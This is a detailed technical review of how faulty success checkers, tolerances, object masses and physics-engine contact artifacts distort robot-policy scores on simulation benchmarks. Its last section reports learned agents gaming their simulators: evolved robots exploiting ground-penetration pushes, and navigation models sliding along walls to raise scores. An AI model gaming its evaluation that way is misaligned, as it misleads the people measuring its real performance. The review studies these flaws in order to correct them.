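Ten of RoboTwin's 20 false successes are harder to classify. In each, the episode ends while the robot is still holding the object. Eight come from the gripper command. The other two, in "place bread skillet" and "put bottles dustbin", come from checkers that have no release condition. Song and colleagues continued these ten simulations with the gripper commanded open, and each time the object ended up in the correct place. It dropped a few centimetres into its slot or onto its plate or mat, or stayed in the hand that was meant to receive it.

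These are still errors under the audit's definition, because it judges only the state at which the benchmark gives its verdict. That seems harsh for the eight command cases, where the policy has already commanded the gripper to open and the object will drop unless the policy reverses the command almost at once. The two cases without a release condition are more serious, because the policy may not have sent an open command. The recorded episode would look the same whether the robot was about to release the bread or would have held it over the skillet indefinitely. Drops of a few centimetres are also weak evidence about a mouse released from 21 cm, which is more likely to bounce off.

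RoboTwin's list of defects leans towards leniency only if these ten are counted. Without them, the benchmark has 10 false successes and 11 false rejections. The scores of real policies are a better guide than these counts, because they show which defects matter in practice.

### Repairing the checkers

Song and colleagues repaired the parts of each checker in the order the checker uses them. They first replaced proxies with physical measurements, so that a gripper counts as holding an object when its links press on the object and as having released it when they don't. They then added the conditions that the instruction requires and removed the ones it doesn't mention. Finally, they required the conditions to hold for one second. They changed tolerances only to fix defects in the tolerances themselves.

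They tested the repairs in two ways. First, they checked that the scripted expert still passed, and the repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes. Second, they used the states that had exposed the 61 defects as regression tests, rerunning them to confirm that the known faults were gone.

Neither test can reveal a new mistake on the kinds of episodes that policies produce. Expert episodes are a favorable sample, particularly on RoboTwin, which drops starting scenes where the expert fails. Zhou and colleagues had to skip 968 starting scenes to score 2,060 episodes. The one-second rule also adds a requirement that no instruction contains, so a policy that finishes the task half a second before the time limit would fail it.

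### What happened to the scores

For the re-scoring, both checkers were run on the same episodes, and the policy kept running after the original checker had returned success. This makes the comparison more lenient than the audit, because a policy that gets credit while still holding the object and then releases it properly also passes the repaired check.

| Benchmark and policy | Original success rate (%) | Repaired (%) | Verdicts changed (% of episodes) |
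|---|---|---|---|
| **RoboTwin 2.0, all 50 tasks** | | | |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 3.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| Evo-1 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 5.2 |
| X-VLA | 64.9 | 61.6 | 4.7 |
| π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| **RoboCasa365, 13 tasks with defects** | | | |
| GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | 37.7 | 33.8 | 5.4 |
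| REKI-2B | 29.8 | 28.2 | 1.5 |
| **RoboDojo, 11 tasks with defects** | | | |
| Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| StarVLA (QwenPI) | 5.5 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| StarVLA (QwenOFT) | 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Scores fell on RoboTwin and RoboCasa365 and rose on RoboDojo, as expected from the audit. No verdicts changed for two other policies on RoboCasa365, π0.5 and π0. On RoboTwin, a policy's score can drop by less than the share of verdicts that changed, because some episodes gained credit while others lost it.

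The largest change, 9.1% for VPP, is 10 out of 110 episodes, since Song and colleagues ran the 11 RoboDojo tasks with known defects on 10 starting layouts each. If the other 31 tasks had no defects and every task counted equally, the change for the whole benchmark would be about 2.4%. Under the same assumptions, the 6.1% change for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on RoboCasa365, where the re-scoring covered 13 of 50 tasks, would be about 1.6%. These estimates would be too low if SimAudit missed defects in the other tasks. The published percentages cover the full set of tasks only for RoboTwin.

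Most of the changes on RoboTwin didn't come from the defects that dominate the audit's list. The five policies had 205 changed verdicts between them:

- 92 were presses that never touched the target;
- 50 were successes that didn't last a second;
- 30 were false rejections;
- 18 were false successes due to a missing condition;
- 15 were grasps that the checker had inferred from the command.

The gripper command accounts for 15 of RoboTwin's 31 defects but a much smaller share of the changed verdicts, probably because most policies go on to open the gripper. The audit lists only one transient-success defect on RoboTwin, yet the one-second rule reversed 50 verdicts, including one for a phone that tipped over soon after the robot had placed it on its stand. This suggests that the audit undercounted transient-success defects.

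The false presses occurred in three tasks: "click bell", "click alarmclock" and "press stapler". The original checker for these tasks relies on a contact that the simulator can report across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so a policy can lower its gripper towards the bell, stop short and still be scored as successful. On "click bell", X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5 lost all of its successes. LingBot-VA's score on that task didn't change. The number of changed verdicts implies that X-VLA ran about 20 episodes per task, so it fell from roughly 19 successes to 4. LingBot-VA's total implies only about five episodes per task, so its result is weaker evidence that it avoids false presses.

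Results on "Move stapler pad" changed in the opposite direction. The original checker requires a particular rotation that the instruction doesn't mention, and it rejected a stapler that π0.5 had put on the mat because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. Evo-1 went from no successes on this task to succeeding in most episodes.

A single error rate for RoboTwin's checkers would be misleading, because the rate depends on the policy and on whether false successes are counted as a share of recorded successes or of true failures. About 10% of π0.5's original successes turned out to be false, against 3% for the two LingBot policies. But if the repaired checkers are taken as correct, the original ones passed about a third of each LingBot policy's true failures and only about 8% of π0.5's, because the LingBot policies fail much less often.

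Even so, the policies kept the same order on all three benchmarks, though this is weaker evidence of robustness than it might appear. On RoboTwin, two of the four gaps between neighbouring policies were about 19 and 25 points, too wide for a shift of three or four points to close. The other two were under four points, and the order held because both policies in each pair lost similar amounts. On RoboDojo, the gap between Rex-M1 and VPP shrank from six episodes to one, with 44 successes against 43. Sampling error on 110 episodes is nearly five percentage points for each policy, so a second run could easily reverse their order. On RoboCasa365, the gap between the two versions of GR00T widened from 3.5 points to 5.

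All of these figures measure disagreement between two pieces of code. Annotators confirmed the 61 constructed defects, but Song and colleagues report no similar check of the re-scored episodes, apart from four that they illustrate with pictures. If the repaired checkers make mistakes, some of the verdicts they changed were originally correct. The figures also leave out any errors that both versions share.

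## Can a threshold or an unstated condition change which method looks better?

A threshold or an unstated condition can change which method looks better on single tasks and between methods that perform about equally well. Song and colleagues found that repairing checkers left the order of policies unchanged, but in an audit Chen and colleagues published two months earlier, repairs repeatedly changed the order. Chen and colleagues compared one robot policy with three faster versions of itself, so the true differences were probably small. Most of the reversals are smaller than the sampling error, but the repairs as a group favour one side of the comparison.

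### Why a shortcut sometimes beats the original

The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model. It generates a short sequence of arm movements by starting from random numbers and correcting them in small steps, each of which requires another pass through part of the network. Acceleration methods save time by skipping some of these passes. DP-Cache computes one correction and reuses it for the next few steps. ProbeFlow compares the direction of the correction at two points and takes fewer, larger steps if the directions agree. Neither method retrains the policy or gives it new information, so the accelerated policy should at best match the original.

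Some papers nevertheless report gains in success rate. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026), which introduced DP-Cache, reports that it raised a policy's success rate on LIBERO's Spatial suite from 75.4% to 78.9%. *ProbeFlow* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.2% on Meta-World, against 82.5% for the full 50-step computation. Four of the six auditors had helped to develop DP-Cache, so they were questioning gains reported for their own method.

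Chen and colleagues consider two explanations: the approximation improves the robot's movements, or the checker's criteria are more lenient for the altered movements. A third possibility is chance. The Meta-World comparison covers 2,500 episodes per method, which gives the difference a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance alone could produce a gap of 0.7 points. In the same experiment, a 10-step computation scored 81.6% and a 20-step one scored 80.6%, even though the 20-step computation is closer to the original.

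### Following the object into the acceptance region

To find out why an accelerated version wins, the auditors take a scene in which it passes and the unaccelerated baseline policy fails. They first confirm both runs had the same instruction, scene and settings. They then plot the paths of the object and the gripper together with the region the checker accepts, and mark the moment of success. If the plot looks suspicious, they watch the video, read the code and ask an expert to confirm the flaw. Finally, they look for the same flaw in related tasks and other benchmarks.

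The checker for RoboTwin's "place shoe" task has an unstated condition that the toe must point left. In the plots, the baseline's shoe is on the mat but points right, while the shoe placed by DP-Cache-Fast, the more aggressive of two DP-Cache settings, points left. When the auditors removed the condition, the baseline's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while each accelerated version gained one point. The baseline went from 3 points behind DP-Cache-Fast to 5 points ahead.

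"Put bottles dustbin" has the opposite fault. The instruction is to pick up a bottle and drop it into the bin, but in one episode DP-Cache-Slow knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the accepted region. The repaired checker also requires the gripper that held the bottle to have been directly above the region at some point in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered it, which is about how long an object takes to fall 30 cm. The baseline's success rate stayed at 24%, while DP-Cache-Slow's fell from 28% to 22%.

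Because this search looks at episodes that the accelerated version passes and the baseline fails, it can find only errors that favor the accelerated version. These are false rejections of the baseline and false successes of the accelerated version. The auditors partly made up for this by also checking tasks without a suspicious gain for each flaw they had found.

### Twenty-two bugs and four design limitations

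Chen and colleagues call a flaw a bug if the code departs from the intended task or procedure. They found 22 bugs across seven benchmarks, including nine in RoboTwin.

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction omits something the checker requires | 6 | RoboTwin: the prompt says to grab a block with the left arm, but the checker also requires the right arm to place it on a pad |
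| The instruction conflicts with the demonstration or checker | 3 | VLABench: the prompt says to grasp a painting, but pressing a button passes |
| The policy receives the wrong prompt or stray text | 3 | LIBERO-Plus: the prompt includes camera settings |
| The starting scene is invalid | 3 | LIBERO-PRO: objects keep their positions from another room and fall from midair |
| The evaluation settings are not fixed | 4 | RoboTwin: the same random seed can produce different instructions |
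| The scene depends on earlier episodes | 2 | RoboTwin: the positions of clutter depend on how many episodes have already run |
| A saved scene lacks the checker's targets | 1 | RoboCasa: a successful state can fail when reloaded |

Some of these bugs have large effects without involving the success predicate. LIBERO doesn't specify a version of MuJoCo, its physics engine, and different versions render different images. Using version 3.3.2 instead of 3.8.1 raised π0.5's success rate at picking up a bowl from 62% to 88%.

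The four design limitations are flaws in code that works as its designers intended. Some checkers test only where an object ends up, and some use a single fixed tolerance. The other two limitations are in the simulation, which gives objects unrealistic masses and smooths a policy's movements more than a real robot does.

LIBERO-PRO's stove bug, where the prompt says "on" and the checker requires "off", affects a well-known claim. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that models scoring above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0.0% under changed conditions, and attributed this to memorisation. One of the changes gives the task a new goal. The paper's formal definition of that change replaces the goal predicate but keeps the old instruction, and the loading code did the same. A model that followed the prompt on the changed stove task would therefore fail. LIBERO-PRO's project page gives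 all three tested models 100% on this task before the change and 0% after it.

The jump to 53.2% after the repair was on the Spatial tasks with new goals. With the correct prompts, π0.5 also rises from 8.6% to 20.0% on the Goal tasks and from zero to 10.6% on the Object tasks. Performance therefore drops less than reported, but the drop is still very large on two of the three suites. Correcting the prompts also doesn't help much when the objects have moved. On the Goal suite with changed positions, the success rate stays at 34.0%. The evidence for memorisation is weaker without the zeros, but the remaining drops still support it.

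In RoboCasa's "ArrangeDrinkware", the robot has to move drinkware from one counter to another, but the program that builds the scene sometimes chooses the same counter as the start and the destination. The task is then complete before the robot moves. When the auditors replaced such scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%. All its successes had apparently come from scenes that were already solved, so a null agent, which does nothing, would have scored as well.

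Scenes that are already solved at the start can also distort comparisons. If a share *q* of scenes are already solved and a policy completes a share *p* of the rest, its score is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. When every policy gets the same scenes, the solved ones shrink the gap between two policies but keep their order. RoboCasa, however, could build different scenes from the same seed, so one policy might get more solved scenes than another. If a fifth of scenes are already solved and each policy runs 50 episodes on different scenes, two policies that can't do the task at all will typically differ by about 8 points.

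### Success rate as a function of tolerance

A tolerance can change a ranking even when the checker has no bug. For each episode *i*, let *e*ᵢ be the smallest tolerance at which it would have passed. Under an any-step rule, this is the smallest error at any moment when all the other conditions were true. If they were never all true, *e*ᵢ is infinite. The success rate at tolerance τ is then

S(τ) = (number of episodes with *e*ᵢ ≤ τ) / (number of episodes).

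A policy's success rate at each tolerance is the cumulative distribution of *e*ᵢ, the smallest tolerance at which episode *i* counts as a success. The success rate never falls as the tolerance grows, and a benchmark reports it at a single tolerance. Two policies' curves can cross, because one policy may be very accurate when it works and the other slightly inaccurate every time. Suppose the first policy's five episodes need tolerances of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 80 mm, and the second's need 28, 30, 32, 35 and 40 mm. At 25 mm, the first policy has the higher success rate, 60% to 0%. At 50 mm, the second does, 100% to 60%.

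Loosening a threshold seems to reverse the ranking of two methods on RoboTwin's "scan object" task, in which the robot brings a scanner and an object together. The checker limits both the distance along the scanner's axis and the sideways misalignment. Chen and colleagues held the first limit at 70 mm and varied the second. At the benchmark's 25 mm, the baseline scored 31% and ProbeFlow 36%. At 50 mm, the baseline led by 58% to 50%. So 27% of the baseline's episodes missed the original sideways limit by no more than 25 mm, compared with 14% of ProbeFlow's.

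The instruction doesn't give a number, so it can't settle which tolerance is right. But pictures sometimes show that a tolerance is too strict. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that records by how much each episode passes or fails. The paper applies it to a LIBERO task in which each of two mugs must touch its plate, with its centre within 30 mm of the plate's centre. Of two policies tested, VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 episodes and π0.5 in 45. All five failures missed the limit by no more than 4 mm, with both mugs resting on their plates, and counting them as successes makes the two policies tie.

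Their margins also distinguish near misses from complete failures. When the task was to put a chocolate pudding in a basket, one policy passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, with the puddings in much the same place. A success rate counts that failure the same as a third episode, which failed by 448.5 mm because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead.

Changing the threshold doesn't always change which method looks better. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) uses 2,000 pairs of trials to test whether an extra training objective helps a model that plans a robot's movements. On a stacking task, the improvement remained significant at looser tolerances of 3 cm and 4 cm. On a coffee task, it remained significant up to 3 cm. At 1 cm, both models nearly always failed, so the comparison couldn't show a difference.

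The trials behind that last result stopped at the first success, and the later analysis used the state saved at that moment. A robot stopped as soon as it is close enough can't get closer, so its saved error may be larger than the smallest error it could have reached. Curves drawn from these saved states can therefore be too low at tolerances stricter than the original. Letting every episode run to its time limit avoids the problem.

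Publishing the whole curve of success rate against threshold takes little space. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) does this for two simulated tasks, reaching with a jointed arm and sliding a puck, alongside the usual scores at 10 degrees and 3 cm. Readers can then see whether a result depends on those thresholds.

### A fan that weighs 10 grams

Object masses affect which movements satisfy the success predicate, even though they aren't part of it. In more than 60% of the places where RoboTwin's code creates a movable object, the object gets a default mass of 10 g. The hammer in one task weighs 1 g. LIBERO and RoboCasa calculate most masses from an object's shape and a density of 100 kg per cubic metre, a tenth of water's density, so a dinner plate in LIBERO weighs less than 12 g.

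Chen and colleagues gave objects more realistic masses and ran the same policies again:

| Task and object | Mass (g) | Baseline (%) | DP-Cache-Fast (%) | DP-Cache-Slow (%) | ProbeFlow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, place fan | 10 → 600 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 33 | 51 → 38 | 59 → 34 |
| RoboTwin, hammer | 1 → 600 | 79 → 27 | 87 → 19 | 82 → 19 | 86 → 22 |
| RoboTwin, stack three blocks | 10 → 50 | 26 → 34 | 26 → 31 | 18 → 26 | 28 → 31 |
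| LIBERO, mug in microwave | 31 → 300 | 94 → 60 | 98 → 56 | 94 → 52 | 98 → 50 |
| LIBERO, two mugs | 16 → 250 | 98 → 88 | 94 → 82 | 94 → 82 | 94 → 80 |

On "place fan", a gripper can hold a 10 g fan by its edge, but a 600 g fan slips out. With the heavier fan, the accelerated versions lost most of the successes they had gained over the baseline, which suggests that many of those had depended on weak grasps. Heavier blocks, by contrast, made stacking easier for every version.

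The policies had learned from demonstrations with light objects, so these figures combine two effects. A policy may drop a heavy fan because it grasps poorly in general, or because its training never required a firm grip. To separate the two, the auditors trained each policy further on 100 demonstrations with the corrected mass. The baseline rose from 38% to 53% and DP-Cache-Fast from 33% to 45%, so much of the weakness came from a lack of training at that mass.

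Smoothing in the simulator can also hide a drawback of acceleration. On a bottle-lifting task, the movements that ProbeFlow requested were 2.16 times as jerky as the baseline's. The simulated arm still moved slightly more smoothly with ProbeFlow than with the baseline, but a real arm moved 1.43 times as jerkily. The auditors therefore devised a score that gives each successful episode 1, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 points, depending on how smooth the requested movements are compared with the other methods'. On "scan object", this turned ProbeFlow's lead of 36% to 31% into a deficit of 14.4 to 31. ProbeFlow's score is exactly 0.4 times its success rate, so the size of the reversal comes from the chosen weights, which are no less arbitrary than a tolerance.

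### Which reversals exceed sampling error

Chen and colleagues don't state how many episodes they ran for each score, but the percentages are a good indication. The RoboTwin scores are whole percentages, which fits 100 episodes, and the LIBERO-PRO scores move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which fits 500. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same counts as standard procedure, with 100 episodes per RoboTwin task and 500 per LIBERO suite. The LIBERO mass tests appear to use 50 episodes.

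The table shows the baseline's lead over one accelerated version in percentage points, with an approximate 95% margin of error calculated by treating the two sets of episodes as independent.

| Task and change | Rival | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place shoe, toe direction | DP-Cache-Fast | −3 ± 13 | +5 ± 12 |
| Put bottles dustbin, gripper check | DP-Cache-Slow | −4 ± 12 | +2 ± 12 |
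| Scan object, 25 to 50 mm | ProbeFlow | −5 ± 13 | +8 ± 14 |
| Place fan, mass | DP-Cache-Fast | −21 ± 14 | +5 ± 13 |
| LIBERO-PRO Spatial, prompt | ProbeFlow | −0.2 ± 0.9 | +1.0 ± 6 |

DP-Cache-Fast's 21-point lead on "place fan" before the correction is the only one of the ten leads that is larger than its margin. The heavier fan removed that lead, but the baseline's new 5-point lead could easily be chance. Part of the change may also be regression to the mean. The auditors looked for tasks with surprising gains, and a gain that is partly luck tends to shrink in new episodes.

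On LIBERO-PRO, the paper describes the baseline as moving "from last to first". Before the repair, the baseline and DP-Cache-Fast each had 2 successes in 500 episodes, and the other two versions had 3. After the repair, the baseline had 266 and the others had 264, 261 and 261. The increase is far larger than chance would explain, but all four versions improved, and the differences between them are too small to support either ranking.

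Because the methods faced the same scenes, a fairer test would count only the episodes where one method succeeded and the other failed. If the baseline and DP-Cache-Fast differed on only five shoe episodes and the baseline succeeded on all five, chance would produce a split at least that uneven one time in 16. If they differed on 25 and the baseline succeeded on 15, chance would produce one about 42% of the time. Under the paired test that Jiang and colleagues use, a lead of two episodes in 100, as on "put bottles dustbin", can never be significant.

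Even when two methods start from identical scenes, a difference in processor can distort the comparison. Jiang and colleagues ran the same policy on ten LIBERO tasks with two different processors. The simulated states diverged on all ten tasks, and on five the camera images and the robot's actions also differed. Some episodes succeeded on one processor and failed on the other.

The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that the flaws hurt the baseline more than its rivals. In "place shoe", removing the unstated condition added nine successes for the baseline and one for each of the three accelerated versions. If each added success had been equally likely to go to any of the four, the baseline would get nine or more of the twelve about one time in 2,500. In all nine tasks where the instruction disagreed with the checker or demonstration, the repair raised the baseline's score by at least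 as much as every rival's, or lowered it by no more. The baseline led on two of these tasks before the repairs and on all nine afterwards.

That is hard to attribute to chance, although some of it may come from a one-sided search, since people who look for reasons why the baseline lost tend to find flaws that hurt the baseline.

### Single tasks against averages

The two audits disagree less than they seem to. Song and colleagues ranked policies by their average over many tasks, so one task has little effect on the ranking score. The 8-point swing on "place shoe" changes a 50-task average by 0.16 points. One of their policies lost 75 points on "click bell", and even that lowers its average by only 1.5 points.

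Together, the repairs to the seven RoboTwin tasks with mismatched instructions raise the baseline's average over all 50 tasks by 0.64 points and lower DP-Cache-Fast's by 0.08. A shift of that size would reverse the order of two methods only if they were less than about 0.7 points apart. Independently trained policies are usually further apart than that, but two versions of the same policy may not be.

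Published comparisons often report small gaps between methods. Jiang and colleagues examined claims that a new policy had beaten the previous best result, and checked which would be statistically significant regardless of how the individual episodes had turned out. On LIBERO, 19.8% of the claims passed, and on RoboTwin 2.0, 73.7% did. For many of the claims that failed, a flaw in a few checkers could change the success rate by as much as the reported improvement.

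## What if the simulated state that the predicate reads is wrong?

A correct predicate still gives a misleading score if the simulator's physics engine moves objects in impossible ways. Zhou and colleagues documented many such episodes in October 2026. In one, the policy LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond physics step, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket and the benchmark records a failure.

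The checker's verdict is correct here, because the can is outside the basket, and people would give the same verdict. When robotics engineers watched 60 videos of six other tasks, they agreed with the benchmark about whether the robot had completed the task in 59 of them. Comparing the checker with human verdicts would therefore not expose the problem.

### An overlap that doesn't exist

Zhou and colleagues use the term *contact artifact* for motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's touch nor gravity explains. Their replay tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and looks for objects that change speed abruptly just after touching something. To exclude objects that are only falling, it keeps only those moving more than 1.5 times as fast as a fall would make them move, which is about √(2gΔz) for a drop of height Δz, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It also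 discards objects that something else is carrying, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoves across the floor.

Game developers already knew that objects can shoot apart in PhysX, the engine that RoboTwin uses. *PhysX Best Practices*, from the documentation of the game engine O3DE, warns that an object that intersects the terrain "might rocket into space". There, the overlap is real and the engine pushes the two bodies apart. The can and the basket didn't overlap. The two pieces involved were 21 mm apart when the step began, but PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 mm.

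The error comes from a fixed threshold. PhysX treats the can and the basket as collections of small convex pieces and uses an algorithm called GJK to find the closest points of two pieces. GJK works with triangles, and PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever its shape. The small pieces of a thin wall often produce triangles below that size. GJK then stops early and returns the wrong points, and PhysX measures from the far side of a piece. It reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

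PhysX removes the whole overlap in one step. The median overlap on the can task is 21.5 mm, and removing it in one step takes a speed of about 5.4 metres per second. PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 square millimetres.

### Replaying an episode with one setting changed

Finding out whether the ejection decided an episode's outcome requires rerunning the episode without the ejection and with everything else the same. Restarting from a state saved shortly before the ejection is unreliable because PhysX keeps internal contact information that a saved state doesn't include, according to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, which recommends restarting from the beginning. SimuGuard therefore rebuilds the scene from its random seed and reapplies every recorded command from the first step.

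SimuGuard can then change one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. Everything up to that moment stays identical, so any difference in the outcome comes from the change. On the can task, 21 of LingBot-VA's failures contained an artifact:

| Setting changed | Failures that became successes | Can's median peak speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Range at which PhysX computes contacts, 10 to 1 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 |
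| Speed at which PhysX separates bodies, capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 |
| Can's mass, 10 to 100 g | 14 of 21 | 3.72 |
| More iterations of the contact solver | 12 of 21 | 11.20 |

The speeds also include those from 16 successful episodes with an artifact. When Zhou and colleagues applied the speed cap from the first step, it also turned the two failures without an artifact into successes, so that version of the test couldn't separate the effect of the ejection from other effects.

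These replays show that the ejection decided most of the failures, but not that the threshold caused the ejection. To test the threshold, Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code on recorded positions outside the simulator. The code returned all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the threshold from version 5.4.0, it returned none of them, while four real overlaps kept their depth. They then changed only the threshold inside RoboTwin's simulator and ran the scripted expert on 60 starting scenes of the can task. The number of episodes with an artifact fell from 18 to 1.

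### Bounds on the true success rate

Most of the failures with an artifact come from five RoboTwin tasks that put objects into baskets or stack bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contain an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. The benchmark's scripted expert, which is given the exact position of every object, fails in the same way. It failed on 22 starting scenes of the can task. Sixteen of those failures involved an ejection, and the expert passed 13 of those 16 scenes with the speed cap. RoboTwin drops scenes on which the expert fails, so the artifact also affects which scenes a policy is given.

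An episode that contains an artifact and fails might have failed anyway, and one that succeeds might have succeeded only because of the artifact, for example when an ejected can lands back in the basket. One can still bound the success rate under correct physics. Let N be the number of scored episodes and S the number of successes. Let N_art be the number of episodes with an artifact and S_art the number of successes among them. The lower bound is (S − S_art)/N, which assumes that every episode with an artifact would have failed under correct physics. The upper bound is (S − S_art + N_art)/N, which assumes that every one would have succeeded.

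For LingBot-VA on the five tasks, N = 260, S = 216, |A| = 59 and S_A = 19. The bounds are

(216 − 19)/260 = 75.8% and (216 − 19 + 59)/260 = 98.5%.

The bounds differ by |A|/N, the share of episodes with an artifact. They assume that correct physics would not change the result of any other episode, and they don't account for sampling error.

Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of choosing a single figure:

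| Score | What it assumes | LingBot-VA (%) | HyVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, S/N | Every recorded verdict stands, so each ejection that ends in failure is the policy's fault | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| Replay, with the cap on the ejected object for 0.3 s | The policy would have chosen the same actions without the ejection | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| Exclusion, (S − S_A)/(N − \|A\|) | Episodes with an artifact are as hard as the rest | 98.0 | 95.6 |
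| New episodes with the cap always on | The cap changes nothing else that the task needs | 87.1 | 78.4 |

HyVLA, a vision-language-action model, leads on the reported score but trails under exclusion, so which policy looks better depends on the score used. The assumption behind the last row is wrong. HyVLA's 78.4% is below its lower bound of 86.0%, and its success rate on "place object basket" dropped from 95.0% to 45.5% with the cap on.

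Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay rate as an estimate, but it is probably too low for LingBot-VA. In new episodes with the corrected threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, which is close to the exclusion rate, compared with 89 in the original engine. None of the new episodes contained an artifact. The cap slows the ejection, but the false contact still pushes the object, and a policy that repeats recorded actions can't respond. Of the 40 failures with an artifact, 21 passed when replayed with the cap and 34 when replayed with the corrected threshold.

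The replays with the corrected threshold also test the assumption behind the bounds. Three of the four failures without a detected artifact became successes. If SimuGuard missed an artifact in all three, the upper bound rises to 99.6%. But 27 of the 197 successes without an artifact became failures. The new threshold slightly alters ordinary grasps too, and the recorded actions don't adjust to the difference. Developers who correct a benchmark's engine therefore need to run the policies again. In new runs on 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's score barely changed, from 721 successes in 780 episodes to 719.

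### Does the corrected engine predict real robots better?

Zhou and colleagues ran five models on the five tasks in both engines and then on a real two-armed robot:

| Model | Original engine (of 100) | Corrected engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

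The rank correlation with the real robot, which is 1 when two orders agree exactly, rose from 0.40 to 0.97 with the corrected engine. Most of the improvement comes from HyVLA, which moved from first place to fourth, its rank on the real robot. But it is only one success behind LingBot-VLA in both the corrected engine and the real trials. Zhou and colleagues ran HyVLA on 200 more episodes in each engine. Counting the original episodes, it succeeded in 290 of 300 in the corrected engine, or 96.7%, which would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87. The real trials also covered only three tasks, which differed from the simulated ones, and came after extra training on real demonstrations. So the correction seems to help, but five models are too few to show by how much.

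On RoboDojo, which also uses PhysX, removing artifacts didn't change the ranking of the eight models, and its correlation with the ranking by published real-robot success rates stayed at 0.81. Most of these models failed so often for other reasons that ejections rarely determined an episode's outcome.

SimuGuard's accuracy also varies by benchmark. On the can task, five robotics engineers rated short clips without knowing where they came from. They found physically implausible motion in 37 of the 40 clips that SimuGuard had flagged and in none of 20 difficult clips that it hadn't. A reviewer found a real artifact in only 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo. Counting every flag on RoboLab gives the policy π0.5 bounds of 23.8% and 44.4%. Using the reviewer's findings instead narrows them to 26.8% and 32.6%.

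Artifacts are much rarer on benchmarks that use the MuJoCo engine. They appeared in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes. MuJoCo removes an overlap over several steps. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in and around the basket wall, and in most of them the can and the wall overlapped. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%.

### When agents profit from false physics

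The force that throws a can out of a basket can also move a robot forward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results from programs that improve designs by mutation and selection. In one case, Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots made of small cells, and their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping at the ground and changed how the time step was calculated.

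A better-measured case comes from navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine models that steer a wheeled robot to given coordinates. An episode succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The team scanned a laboratory room to build a simulated copy, then ran the models on the same routes in the room and the copy, for 810 runs in total.

The Habitat simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it, but the real robot stops on contact. Models learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. Habitat also measured the length of each step as the straight-line distance between its start and end, so the recorded path could pass through a wall. This improved the models' scores on a second measure, success weighted by path length, which gives less credit for a detour.

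Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted performance on the real robot. The best combination had no sliding and no random error in the robot's movements:

| Correlation between simulation and reality | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |

The first correlation is weak partly because of a ceiling effect, since all but one of the models succeeded almost every time in the original simulation. The improvement is also probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine models and room that they report. With nine models, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.55 to 0.75.

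Sliding inflated the simulated scores more clearly than it harmed the real robot's performance. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off on a separate set of scanned buildings, the three models trained with it lost 0.24 to 0.31 points of path-weighted success (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the six trained without it lost 0.09 to 0.25. On the real robot, however, the three trained with sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64, in the upper half of a range from 0.33 to 0.74.

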